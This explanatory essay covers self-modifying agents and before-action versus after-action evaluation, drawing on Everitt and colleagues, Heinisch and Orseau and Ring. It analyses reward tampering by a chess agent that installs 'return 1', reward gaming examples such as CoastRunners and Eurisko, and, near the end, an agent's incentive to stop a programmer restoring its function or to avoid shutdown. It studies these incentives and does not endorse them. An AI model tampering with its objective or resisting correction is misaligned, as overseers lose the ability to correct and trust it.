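# Judging an action before or after it is taken, and why judging it afterwards invites reward tampering

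## Background: agents that can change their own utility function

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and a utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each course of events, where a higher number means better by that rule. Most of the theory assumes that the agent works out which action leads to high numbers but cannot change the rule. A physical machine, however, stores its utility function in memory as code or data, on hardware that it may be able to reach. An agent that is good at finding unexpected ways to get a high score may find one that involves changing the rule itself. An action that changes the agent's own future policy or utility function is called a self-modification.

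When an action replaces an agent's utility function, the action can be scored by the function the agent held when it chose or by the one it holds afterwards, and the two scores can differ completely. Ordinary decision theory can skip the question of which function to use. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) built a formal model of this problem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, partly to test an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals.

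### Actions, percepts and policies

At each time step, the agent submits an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) sends back a percept, which is all the information the agent receives on that step. For a program that plays chess through a text window, the string "Knight F3" is an action, and the description of the board that appears next is a percept. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, in order.

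In this literature, a belief is a rule that takes a history and a proposed action and assigns a probability to each percept that might follow. In chess, for instance, it might take an opening as the history and a knight move as the action, and assign a 70% probability to the opponent pushing a pawn. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action.

A policy takes the whole history as its input, so ordinary learning does not count as a change of policy. A program that stops playing an opening after losing with it may have followed a single policy throughout, one that includes the instruction to drop openings that lose. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning algorithms. The algorithms' choices change with experience, but they do not modify themselves in the model's sense.

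### Expected utility and discounting

An agent rarely knows for certain what its action will bring about, so it can judge the action by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would be ranked the same, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

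Decision theorists today mostly use utility as a measure of preference, not necessarily of pleasure, and two utility functions measured this way have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we have no basis for assuming a 10 for Alice equals a 10 for Bob. The same holds for an agent's utility functions before and after it modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues require every utility function in their model to score each step between 0 and 1, which simplifies the arithmetic but doesn't make a 0.6 from one function comparable with a 1 from another.

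A chess program acts over many steps, so its scores need adding up over time, and an endless run of positive scores can add up to infinity. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much the next step counts relative to this one. With γ at 0.9, the score for the current step counts in full, the next at 0.9 of its face value, the one after that at 0.81, and so on:

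total = (score now) + γ × (score next step) + γ² × (score the step after) + …

An agent that scores 1 on every step forever then has a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest total possible when each step scores between 0 and 1.

Discounting also ensures that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function under which the agent should take a particular action at some point, yet always does better by waiting one more step, so no plan is best. Discounting prevents this because the distant future can change the total score only slightly. At γ = 0.9, everything after the fiftieth step contributes at most about 0.05 of the possible 10.

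### Rewards from outside, utility from inside

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, an agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number the environment sends it at each step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that lays out this framework, treats the computation of reward as outside the agent even when it physically happens inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the task facing the agent and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a sensible way to set up a problem, but when the agent is a robot with access to its own circuitry, it assumes away the possibility that the agent could change its own reward.

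A utility function, by contrast, belongs to the agent and can score any feature of the history. The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes a reward-maximising agent as one that pushes up bars on a screen, with no link between the bars and any pattern in the world. A utility function can be defined in terms of the pattern itself. For chess, it might return the latest number on the screen, or return 1 whenever the recorded moves amount to a win.

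Reward-seeking is then a special case, which Everitt and colleagues describe as having a utility function that returns the last reward received. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* drops rewards and has the environment send only observations. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an arrangement in between, where the agent uses rewards as evidence about a true utility function that it doesn't yet know, much as a chess program could work out from its rewards which positions are winning.

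So even when an agent only seeks reward, its score depends on both the number it receives and the internal rule that turns that number into utility. Self-modification changes the rule. Falsifying the number before the agent receives it is a separate problem with separate remedies.

### Choosing a move and a utility function together

In the utility self-modification model of Everitt and colleagues, every action is a pair:

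action at step t = (move in the world, uₜ₊₁)

The move is the part that affects the environment, such as a knight move. The other part, uₜ₊₁, is the utility function the agent will hold at the next step. The agent uses uₜ₊₁ to select its next action, which in turn includes a utility function for the step after. "No modification" means choosing the same function again, so that uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. The agent therefore chooses its utility function at every step, and keeping the current one is one option among many.

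A related model replaces the utility function in the pair with a policy. The two models are similar because, for any policy, one can write a utility function that gives maximum utility exactly when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. An agent that can install any utility function can therefore, in effect, install any policy.

The model makes several simplifications, and the later results lean on them:

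- The agent can install any available function at any step, at no cost. This deliberately overstates what real machines can do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) makes the same assumption and gives the rationale: worst-case results for an agent with unlimited powers of self-modification also hold for one with limited powers.
- The agent knows what each modification will do. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its own future policy too, but it may have had no idea that it would. Everitt and colleagues list the relaxing of this assumption as an important next step.
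- Only the agent changes its utility function. No programmer steps in to restore the old one.
- Utility functions score moves and percepts, and the record of modifications is not among their inputs. The agent's beliefs leave that record out as well: the same move leads to the same percepts with the same probabilities, whichever function the agent installs alongside it.

The last of these leaves self-modifications out of the score, although penalizing them all might seem the easy fix. Some modifications are welcome, such as one that makes the program run faster while leaving its behaviour essentially the same, and it could be hard to write a penalty that exempts all such changes and still covers everything else. Leaving modifications out also simplifies the analysis. Installing a new function does nothing to the world by itself, so it can then matter only through what the agent goes on to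 do or through which function does the scoring.

### The chess agent

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with a generally intelligent agent built to play chess through a text interface. The agent types moves and receives a description of the game along with a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function returns that reward. The designer expects the agent to use its intelligence to find good moves.

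However, a bug in the interface lets it accept commands as well as moves, and one of those commands sets the agent's utility function to "return 1". The new function gives every course of events a score of 1, whether the agent delivers checkmate or loses its queen. The command doesn't change the chess program, which still sends accurate rewards, but those rewards no longer affect the agent's utility.

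The example comes without figures, so here are some. They are invented, and their only merit is easy arithmetic.

| | Score per step by the original function |
|---|---|
| Honest play | 0.6 |
| The step on which the agent installs "return 1" | 0.6 |
| Every step after that | 0.1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, honest play forever totals 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 by the original function. The rewriting step still scores 0.6 because each action pairs a chess move with a choice of utility function, so the agent can make a good move while installing the new function. Afterwards the score drops to 0.1 because the new function, "return 1", rates good and bad moves equally. The example assumes that the agent then plays roughly at random and earns a little reward when it happens to make a legal move.

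### Reward tampering, and how it differs from exploiting a bad reward

Installing "return 1" would be reward tampering, which means improperly influencing the process that produces the score instead of doing the task the score was meant to measure. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) explain that an agent normally changes reality to match the objective, as when an image classifier learns to guess the right labels. Tampering instead changes the objective to match reality, for instance by making every label count as correct. The chess agent's new function does this by giving every position the value of a win.

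An agent can also score highly without doing the task or altering the scoring process. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming. In one of their examples, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners found that it earned more by circling, repeatedly hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats, than by trying to win the race. In another, an elevator controller told to minimise waiting time picks passengers up promptly but never lets them out. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them even if it loses the game.

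The difference matters in practice because the two problems need different remedies. A better reward function fixes the elevator's behavior, though it may have loopholes of its own. It would not help with the chess agent, because the command doesn't exploit a flaw in the original reward. Once an agent has replaced its original function, even a well-written original can affect the agent's behavior only through any part it played in the decision whether to replace it.

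The word "improperly" in the definition excludes legitimate changes to the objective, such as a designer correcting a mistake in the reward function. Everitt and Hutter distinguish tampering from legitimate correction and from accident by the source of the change. They add that a mathematical description of the environment alone isn't enough to determine whether tampering has occurred. One must also specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and what conditions the designer meant to hold.

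"Reward hacking" often covers both specification gaming and reward tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses it as a synonym for specification gaming and divides the cases by whether the fault lies in the score or in a poorly constrained environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Under that scheme, the chess agent would probably count as exploiting an environment bug, since its command gets in through a faulty interface. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments, treats specification gaming and reward tampering as related but distinct. For an agent that can rewrite its own utility function, "reward tampering" is the more useful term because it distinguishes cases where the designer's rule no longer produces the score from cases where it still does.

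## What "before" and "after" mean

### One index apart

Let hₜ be the history up to and including step t, which includes the action the agent is now choosing and the percept that will follow. The agent has the utility function uₜ when it chooses, and its action sets the next one, uₜ₊₁, which may be the same function or a new one. Before-action evaluation scores the step as uₜ(hₜ), while after-action evaluation scores it as uₜ₊₁(hₜ).

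When the chess agent makes a good move and installs "return 1" in the same turn, the original function scores that turn 0.6 and the new function scores it 1. Both functions score the same move and the same reply.

An agent that plans ahead has to score later steps too. Everitt and colleagues write each total as a discounted sum. In the notation used here:

before-action total = expected value of uₜ(hₜ) + γ × uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² × uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

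after-action total = expected value of uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ × uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ² × uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

In the before-action total, one function scores the whole future, including steps when the agent will no longer hold it. If the chess agent expects its memory to contain "return 1" from tomorrow, before-action evaluation still scores tomorrow's games by the rewards they bring. In the after-action total, whichever function the agent holds after each step scores that step, so the scoring function can change from step to step.

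The "present" function in before-action evaluation is the one the agent holds now, which may differ from the one its designer wrote. If the chess agent has somehow installed "return 1", that is its present function, and before-action evaluation rates every move equally from then on. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure an agent's performance separately, by the total it can actually expect according to u₁, its initial function.

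### When the two rules agree

If only one utility function is available, as with the ordinary agent of decision theory, uₜ₊₁ equals uₜ at every step and the two totals are identical. They are also identical for an agent that can rewrite its policy but not its utility function. Such an agent can still do itself a lot of harm, but the harm gets the same score under either rule.

Even when many functions are available, both rules give the same score to any plan that leaves the utility function alone. Honest play by the chess agent, for example, scores 6 under both. The scores can differ only for plans that change the function. If one rule scores such a plan below 6 and the other scores it above 6, the agent switches from honest play to that plan under the second rule.

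After-action evaluation also compares scores that have no common unit. An honest turn scores 0.6 under the original function, while a turn that rewrites the function to "return 1" scores 1 under the new one. Before-action evaluation avoids this problem because it scores all the plans with a single function.

### Both agents calculate before they act

Despite the name "after-action", both kinds of agent calculate before acting, because an agent needs scores in order to choose. The after-action agent predicts the verdict it would give after each possible action, and picks the action with the best one.

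This prediction is easier because the agent selects uₜ₊₁ as part of the action. It knows exactly which function will do the scoring and can run that function on imagined histories without installing it first. Neither kind of agent knows which percept will arrive, so both average over the possible percepts according to their beliefs.

The present function uₜ appears in the after-action total only where the agent considers keeping it. So two after-action agents with the same history, beliefs and functions to choose from will rank their actions identically, even if one currently wants to win at chess and the other wants to lose. Two before-action agents with those opposite goals would usually choose differently.

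### The contrast with ex ante and ex post

Economists distinguish between judging a decision ex ante, on the information available before the outcome is known, and ex post, on the information available afterwards. For the walker with the umbrella, taking it had the higher expected utility, 5 against 4, so it was the right choice ex ante. If the day then stays dry, leaving it at home would have been worth 10, so that was the better choice ex post. The walker has learned about the weather but still values dry clothes and free hands as much as before.

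Before-action and after-action evaluation use the same information but differ in whose values they apply to it. To illustrate both distinctions, suppose the chess agent's 0.6 for the rewriting turn is the average of two equally likely rewards, 0.8 if the opponent replies badly and 0.4 if the opponent replies well. The opponent then replies well.

| When the calculation takes place | Score by the agent's function at the time of choice | Score by the agent's function after the action |
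|---|---|---|
| Before acting, with the reply unknown | 0.6 (before-action evaluation) | 1 (after-action evaluation) |
| Afterwards, with the reply known | 0.4 (hindsight by the old standard) | 1 (hindsight by the new standard) |

The top row is ex ante, the bottom row is ex post, and the columns differ in the standard used. Both evaluation rules are in the top row, so both are ex ante in the economists' sense.

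The agent has replaced the function that produces the 0.4 in the bottom row, so it no longer has any reason to calculate that score. A designer who kept a copy of the original function could still calculate it, and would see that the turn went worse than expected. The agent, which now scores the turn with "return 1", would not judge its action a mistake.

### Either kind of agent can care about the future

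A before-action agent can give later consequences as much weight as an after-action agent can, because the discount factor γ appears in both totals and a designer could combine any value of γ with either rule. The discount factor sets how much later steps count, while the index on u determines which function scores them.

With γ at 0, an agent considers only the current step, but it can still use after-action evaluation, which scores the rewriting turn at 1 instead of 0.6. With γ at 0.99, a win fifty steps away counts for about 0.6 of its value, so a before-action agent may well give up its queen now to get that win, while still judging the future by the function it holds today.

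The vocabulary in this literature makes the mistake easier. Everitt and colleagues' table of agents lists the utility each one uses as "current" or "future". These labels refer to which utility function is used for scoring, so an agent listed under "current" may still be planning years ahead.

### Heinisch's three agents

Anja Heinisch had drawn a similar distinction in 2012 in *Universal agents and utility functions*. She started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and gave it a utility function in place of rewards. She imagined that the agent reads its current goals off a screen, and asked how it should plan if the screen shows different goals at different times. The agent knows in advance what the screen will show, including any effect of its own actions.

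Heinisch described three ways to plan:

- Agent 1 pursues the goals on the screen now, and acts as if it will go on pursuing them.
- Agent 2 anticipates the changes, and tries to do well at each step by the goals on the screen at that step.
- Agent 3 looks ahead to the last step it plans for, and judges everything by the goals on the screen then.

To compare them, she used the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment by the AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In it, an agent can have maximal utility from then on by agreeing to become a "Simpleton" that takes the same default action forever.

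Heinisch first considered a version where the agent will become a Simpleton at the next step whatever it does. Agent 1 carries on as before. Agent 2 concentrates on the current step, since every later step will get the maximum score anyway. Agent 3 has no reason to prefer one action to another, because its final function rates all futures equally, so it has to fall back on whatever method it has for breaking ties.

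When the agent does have a choice, Agent 3 always accepts the gambit. Agent 1 chooses as it normally would, and its answer depends on whether its present goals concern the change. If they don't concern which function is stored in memory, it is indifferent between accepting and refusing, because it doesn't foresee that it will behave differently afterwards.

Agent 2 accepts if the later gain, scored by the new function, is greater than the immediate loss, scored by the present one. Suppose that normal activity scores 0.6 per step, that accepting takes one step, which scores 0, and that every later step then scores 1. Leaving out discounting, Agent 2 loses 0.6 now by accepting and gains 0.4 on each later step. It therefore refuses if one step remains after this one, because it would gain only 0.4, and accepts if two remain, because it would gain 0.8. Heinisch compared this with people who choose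 bliss over the power to achieve things later, especially when they could not have achieved much anyway.

Agent 2 is therefore close to an after-action evaluator, except that it scores the step on which the change happens with the old function, whereas after-action evaluation already uses the new one. Agent 2's present goals keep their influence for exactly one step, which will rarely be enough to change the decision when the future is long.

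The choice of rule matters much less in another version of the gambit. LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* describes an offer of extremely high reward, more than the agent could get by doing anything else, which a utility-maximising agent accepts. If the agent's present function returns the reward it receives, the deal scores highest by that function, so a before-action agent would accept it too. In Heinisch's version, the maximum score comes from the function that replaces the old one, so whether the deal looks good depends on which function is used to score it.

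Heinisch rejected Agent 1 because it is dynamically inconsistent, meaning it makes plans that rely on later choices it predictably won't make. She rejected Agent 3 because it will wirehead whenever it can, which in her usage means getting a high score by tampering with its own goals. That left Agent 2, and she asked readers to point out its flaws.

One commenter replied that Agent 2 would wirehead too, since it would steer towards utility functions that are large and easy to satisfy. Heinisch agreed that it probably would, depending on how many steps were left and how bad the change was by its present goals. So she preferred Agent 2 only tentatively, and because she assumed that an agent that sticks to its present goals must plan as badly as Agent 1 does.

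### The fourth agent

A small game from the comments on Heinisch's post shows why that assumption is wrong. An agent chooses twice whether to send A or B. Between the two choices, a program changes the payoffs stored in the agent's memory, and the agent can foresee this.

| First and second choice | Original payoff | Payoff after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | −1 |
| A, B | −1 | 10 |
| B, A | 0 | 0 |
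| B, B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 wants the 10 for A, A, so it starts with A. By the second choice its payoffs have changed, and it sends B. The result is A, B, the worst outcome under its original payoffs.

A better planner works backwards. If it sends A now, its later self will send B to get 10 rather than −1. If it sends B now, its later self will again send B, to get 1 rather than 0. So it can reach only A, B and B, B, which are worth −1 and 1 by its original payoffs. It therefore sends B first and gets 1, which avoids the worst outcome, though it can't get the 10 it would like best.

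Agent 3, which judges by the final payoffs, also sends A and then B, but does so deliberately, and counts the result as 10. Agent 1 makes the same moves by mistake, so an observer who saw only the moves couldn't tell which rule an agent was using.

The fourth agent, which another commenter proposed, is a better planner. It judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later choices using the functions it will hold when it makes them. The commenter suggested thinking of it as a group of agents, one for each utility function, playing a game against each other. Each predicts what the next will do and chooses the best response according to its own utility function. The fourth agent refuses Heinisch's version of the Simpleton Gambit because a Simpleton would pursue the agent's present goals poorly.

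Heinisch at first thought this was the same as Agent 2. After the two had worked through the notation together, she accepted that it was different and wrote that she liked it, though it was no longer really AIXI. AIXI treats the agent as standing outside the world it predicts, so the agent has no straightforward way to predict its own later decisions. Heinisch thought that after many observations the agent might come to favour a model of the world that contained a simplified version of itself, and could use that model to estimate its future actions, but she was far from sure.

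The exchange separates two things that Agent 1 had combined, the function that scores the future and the choices the agent expects to make in it. Agent 1 and the fourth agent both use before-action evaluation, but only the fourth forecasts its own behaviour correctly. Agent 1's inconsistency comes from its bad forecast, so it isn't an argument against judging by present values. Everitt and colleagues later built the same separation into their model, where an ignorant agent plans much like Agent 1 and a realistic agent plans much like the fourth.

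In the A and B game the agent doesn't tamper with anything, since an outside program changes the payoffs whatever the agent does. The two rules can lead to different choices whenever a utility function changes, even by accident or because a programmer corrects a mistake. The agent has an incentive to tamper only when it can influence the change.

### A judge who looks at the results

"After" can also mean that an outside judge waits until an action has had its effects before giving a verdict. In Heinisch's example, an AIXI agent receives a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button, and Bob can look at what the agent has done before he decides whether to push.

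The agent's utility function need not change in this arrangement. If it always counts Bob's button presses, before-action and after-action evaluation give every plan the same score. But the agent may still find that threatening Bob, deceiving him or replacing him with someone more compliant is easier than doing what he wants, and switching from one rule to the other would not protect him.

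## Why an agent that judges afterwards rewrites its utility function

The chess agent can type a command that makes its utility function return 1 for every course of events. If the agent uses after-action evaluation, typing that command is the best thing it can do. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent can change its utility function.
2. The agent foresees which function the change will leave in place.
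3. The changed function scores the action that made the change, and also scores whatever follows while it stays in place.
4. At least one available function gives every course of events the maximum score.

If all four hold, the agent can get the maximum score now and on every later step by installing that function, and nothing it could do on the chessboard would score higher.

### Testing the premises

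The easiest assumption to accept is that the agent has access to its utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* describes self-modification as hard to avoid in complex environments, because an agent may edit its own code, exploit a bug or influence its operator.

The obvious defence is to prevent the agent from modifying its utility function. Douglas Lenat did this with Eurisko, a program he developed in the late 1970s that could change its own heuristics and goals. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes a rule in Eurisko that only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It earned a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for anything good that happened. Lenat's remedy was to separate the reward function's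 code from the code that Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy thinks such a barrier is likely to work for systems below human level, but he predicts that a superintelligent system would hack it, get a third party to do so, or try to influence the system's designers. If the barrier does hold, the argument that an agent will rewrite its utility function doesn't apply.

The agent needs only limited foresight. It has no reason to type the command if it has no idea what the command does, but it doesn't need to be certain. Suppose typing the command uses up the turn, and a failed command counts as an illegal move and scores 0. With the earlier figures and a discount factor of 0.9, success is worth 10 to the after-action agent, failure is worth 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and never trying is worth 6. The agent should try if it thinks the chance of success is above 0.6/4.6, or about 13%. If a failed attempt leaves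 the agent no worse off, any chance above zero is enough. The agent also needs to predict only which function will be in its memory, not how it will behave afterwards.

In after-action evaluation, the new function does the scoring by definition, so the question is whether anyone would build a machine that works this way. One commenter on *Universal agents and utility functions* argued that every machine must work this way, because any physical agent computes some internal measure and selects its behaviour by the result. The commenter concluded that the agent's goal is, by definition, to make the measure high, and that it will therefore always choose to change the measure.

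I don't think this follows, and the chess agent shows why.

A machine can use its current measure to score imagined futures and pick the action whose future scores highest. If the chess agent works this way, it scores the rewriting plan poorly, because its current measure rewards good chess and the plan leads to bad chess. The commenter's conclusion holds only for a machine that picks actions by predicting the score its measure will give later, which is a form of judging afterwards. Everitt and colleagues think reinforcement learning produces such agents, since it builds them to optimise the utility of each time step. Whether trained systems fit that description is an empirical question.

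The last premise, that some available function scores everything at the maximum, is stronger than it needs to be. In the model, every function scores each step between 0 and 1, so no function can beat one that always returns 1. But a function that always returned 0.7 would total 7, which is still more than honest play scores, so the agent would still have a reason to tamper. A function that returned 1 for any legal move would also beat honest play, provided the agent could always find a legal move. Yampolskiy lists a similar scenario, in which a machine stops rewarding complicated behaviour and starts rewarding simple actions, or states of the universe that would have come about anyway.

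If honest play already earns the maximum score of 1 on every turn, rewriting the utility function can only match it, so the agent has no incentive to rewrite. Removing the upper limit on scores wouldn't help, because the agent could then give itself 10 points for an action that used to earn one, or 100, or a million. No function would be the best to install, since another would always give a higher score. Yampolskiy expects such a program to end up spending all its time changing the weights.

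### The hedonistic value function and Theorem 14

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that uses after-action evaluation at every step hedonistic, because it wants to be in situations that it will rate highly when it gets there. They define its values with two equations that refer to each other. In simplified notation:

Q(h, aₜ) = expected value of [uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ × V(hₜ)]

V(hₜ) = Q(hₜ, the action that the policy picks after hₜ)

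Q is the value of taking the action aₜ after the history h, and V is the value of having reached a history. The history hₜ is h plus aₜ and the percept that follows it. Repeatedly substituting each equation into the other gives the after-action total.

Theorem 14 of their paper concerns u′, the function that returns 1 for every history. Take any move at all, good or bad, and consider the policy that makes this move and installs u′ at every step. According to the theorem, no other policy has a higher value, whatever the history so far. The proof takes four steps:

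1. Every utility function in the model scores a step at 1 or less, so no policy can total more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
2. The rewriting policy installs u′ at every step, so u′ is the function that scores every step.
3. Since u′ returns 1 for every history, each step scores 1 whichever percept arrives, and the expected score is also 1.
4. The policy's total is therefore 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible.

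With γ at 0.9, the chess agent gets a total of 10 if it rewrites its utility function and 6 if it plays honestly. If it plays one more honest turn before rewriting, it gets 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, so it does best by rewriting immediately. Getting better at chess would narrow the gap, but even an agent that averaged 0.99 per turn would total 9.9 from honest play and still do better by rewriting.

The proof requires the agent to know what it is installing, but it doesn't depend on any of the agent's other beliefs. The result would be the same even if the agent were badly wrong about how its opponent will reply.

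Restoring the original function at regular intervals wouldn't change the result either. Yampolskiy discusses a proposal to let an agent make edits to its reward function that expire after a short time, and objects that the agent could make one temporary edit after another. The policy in the theorem does this by reinstalling u′ at every step.

"Optimal" here means that no policy scores higher, so other policies may tie. An agent that installed a function that returns 1 for any legal move, and then always moved legally, would also total 10. The theorem gives no reason to prefer "return 1" to that function, although an agent with the legal-move function would still have to follow the rules of chess.

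### Foreseeing the bad chess makes no difference

The definition above assumes that the agent's current policy will pick all the later actions, even though installing a new utility function will change how the agent chooses. If the theorem depends on this mistake, an agent that could foresee itself playing random chess might reconsider installing the new function.

Everitt and colleagues note that one could easily change the definition so that the newly installed policy picks the later actions, and that an equivalent of Theorem 14 would still hold. They don't give a proof, but the reason is fairly simple. With this change, the agent correctly predicts a long run of lost games, but "return 1" scores each lost game at 1. Its later self also judges actions afterwards, so it can keep getting the maximum score of 1 on every step by leaving the function alone, and the total is still 10.

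Better foresight therefore helps the agent predict how well it will play chess after rewriting its utility function, but doesn't change its decision to rewrite it. An agent that judges actions beforehand would refuse given the same forecast, because it would use its original function to score the games it expected to lose.

### What it adds to score the latest action

After-action evaluation lets the new function score later steps, and also the step on which the agent installs it. To see how much that one step matters, compare a rule that scores each step by the function in force when the step begins:

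start-of-step total = expected value of uₜ(hₜ) + γ × uₜ₊₁(hₜ₊₁) + γ² × uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₂) + …

Under this rule, the old function scores the rewriting step and the new function scores every later step. Suppose also that rewriting lowers the old function's score for that step by c, perhaps because typing the command leaves less time to find a good move. The comparison below is this report's own derivation from the definitions and the invented chess figures, not a result from Everitt and colleagues.

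Rewriting gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on every later step, for a discounted total of 0.4 × γ/(1 − γ). The start-of-step rule subtracts c from this total. After-action evaluation instead adds another 0.4 for the rewriting step and does not subtract c, because "return 1" scores that step at 1 however badly it went.

| Discount factor γ | Gain from rewriting, after-action evaluation | Gain from rewriting, start-of-step rule |
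|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 − c |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 − c |
| 0 | 0.4 | −c |

An after-action agent still rewrites its utility function when γ is 0, so that it cares only about the current step. Under the start-of-step rule, an equally short-sighted agent gains nothing by rewriting, and even a tiny penalty deters it. Making an agent short-sighted can therefore prevent this kind of tampering only under the start-of-step rule.

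The choice between these two rules matters much less for an agent that looks far ahead. The gap between the columns is 0.4 + c at every discount factor, and c can't be more than 0.6, because the old function can't score the step below 0. At γ = 0.9 the agent rewrites under either rule. Once γ is above 0.6, no possible loss on the rewriting step outweighs the later gains. Most of a far-sighted agent's incentive to rewrite comes from letting future functions score future steps, and that part would remain even if the new function never scored the action that installed it.

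The cost c could also be a deliberate penalty. Yampolskiy mentions proposals to give an AI a "revulsion" towards modifying its reward function. If the revulsion is part of the function being replaced, an after-action agent ignores it, because the agent judges the change by the new function, which doesn't contain the revulsion. Under the start-of-step rule, the penalty would count, but only once, and it would have to outweigh all the later gains. The penalty would also require a utility function that can detect modifications, which Everitt and colleagues' model rules out.

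### The Simpleton Gambit

In its original form, Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit (2011) doesn't require the agent to judge actions after taking them, although it is often described as a story about tampering. An agent that accepts the gambit gives up its freedom to act in return for maximal utility. In the 2011 paper, the environment can read the agent's code, which is enough to check whether the agent has kept its side of the deal.

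Whether an agent should accept depends on what its utility function measures. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, defines several kinds of agent. A goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations show that it has reached its goal. A knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility the more hypotheses about its environment it rules out. A survival agent gets a utility of 1 on each step where it still has its original code, and 0 otherwise.

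In Yampolskiy's summary of the 2011 results, goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents choose to modify their code when pressure from the environment makes this the way to maximise utility, and the survival agent never does. The survival agent refuses the gambit because accepting would change its code, and every later step would then score 0 whatever else it received. An agent therefore has reason to accept only if the environment can deliver what its utility function counts. This condition is easiest to meet for a reward-seeking agent, since the environment can send the reward directly.

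In all these cases, the agent can use its present function to decide, because it already values the payment. Heinisch removed the payment by assuming that the choice changes nothing in the environment except the agent, so the high score in her version comes entirely from the replacement function.

The two versions also differ in what happens if the agent is wrong. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the gambit, an agent that only thinks it is facing the gambit can end up with a very low payoff, because it gives up its future actions and gets nothing in return. In Heinisch's version, the agent doesn't depend on anyone else to deliver the reward. Once the new function is in place, it scores every future at the maximum, including futures the old function would have rated as disasters.

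Heinisch's Agent 2 follows the start-of-step rule and accepts only if the later gain exceeds the immediate loss. For the chess agent, that condition is c < 0.4 × γ/(1 − γ), where γ takes the place of the number of steps remaining. An after-action agent doesn't need this condition and accepts whenever honest play would score less than the maximum.

### After the rewrite

Theorem 14 proves that no plan scores higher than rewriting the utility function. After the rewrite, the quality of the agent's chess no longer matters, so within the model the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another, and the theorem doesn't establish what it will do next.

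Something similar happened to Eurisko. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of leaving the program running overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive discoveries, so it could meet its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. The parallel is loose, because Lenat's account doesn't show that the program predicted its future scores and made the change to raise them.

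Everitt and colleagues worry more about another outcome, in which the agent cares only about surviving so that it can keep receiving its new scores. They call this a survival agent and consider it the most problematic way for any of their agents to fail, because it could be hard to stop. They give computer viruses as a very simple example. They say the agent might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down, but the paper doesn't cover the exact conditions for each outcome.

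Some of those conditions follow from the definitions. Suppose a programmer is about to restore the chess agent's original function and lock it so the agent can't change it again. If the programmer succeeds, the agent gets 1 for the current turn and then has to play honest chess, for an after-action total of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If the agent can stop the programmer, it gets 10, so it has a strong reason to. If the programmer restores the function but doesn't lock it, the agent can install "return 1" again on its next turn and loses nothing.

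The after-action agent has this reason to resist because its evaluation rule would use the restored function to score later turns. An agent that judged the whole future by "return 1" would not object to losing that function, because it gives the maximum to every future, including the one in which the programmer succeeds.

Whether the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown depends instead on how it scores the steps after someone switches it off. If "return 1" still scores them, the total is 10 either way and the agent is indifferent. If those steps score 0, being switched off after ten steps gives a total of about 6.5, so the agent has a reason to stay on.

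Whether the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off depends even on the scale of the scores. If scores ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the best function to install would be "return 0", and being switched off, which scores 0 per step, would be just as good as carrying on. The model doesn't include shutdown, and only the agent can change the function, so Theorem 14 can't tell us how the agent would respond to shutdown or to changes made by others.

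Ring and Orseau describe a special case in which the drive to survive does appear. Their reward-seeking agent can set its own reward signal, which is tampering with an input rather than with the utility function. Its program is either the original or a Simpleton, whose reward is always 0. If the agent knows its environment perfectly, it will give itself a reward of 1 exactly when its program is the original. Ring and Orseau define the survival agent's utility the same way, so the two agents behave identically.

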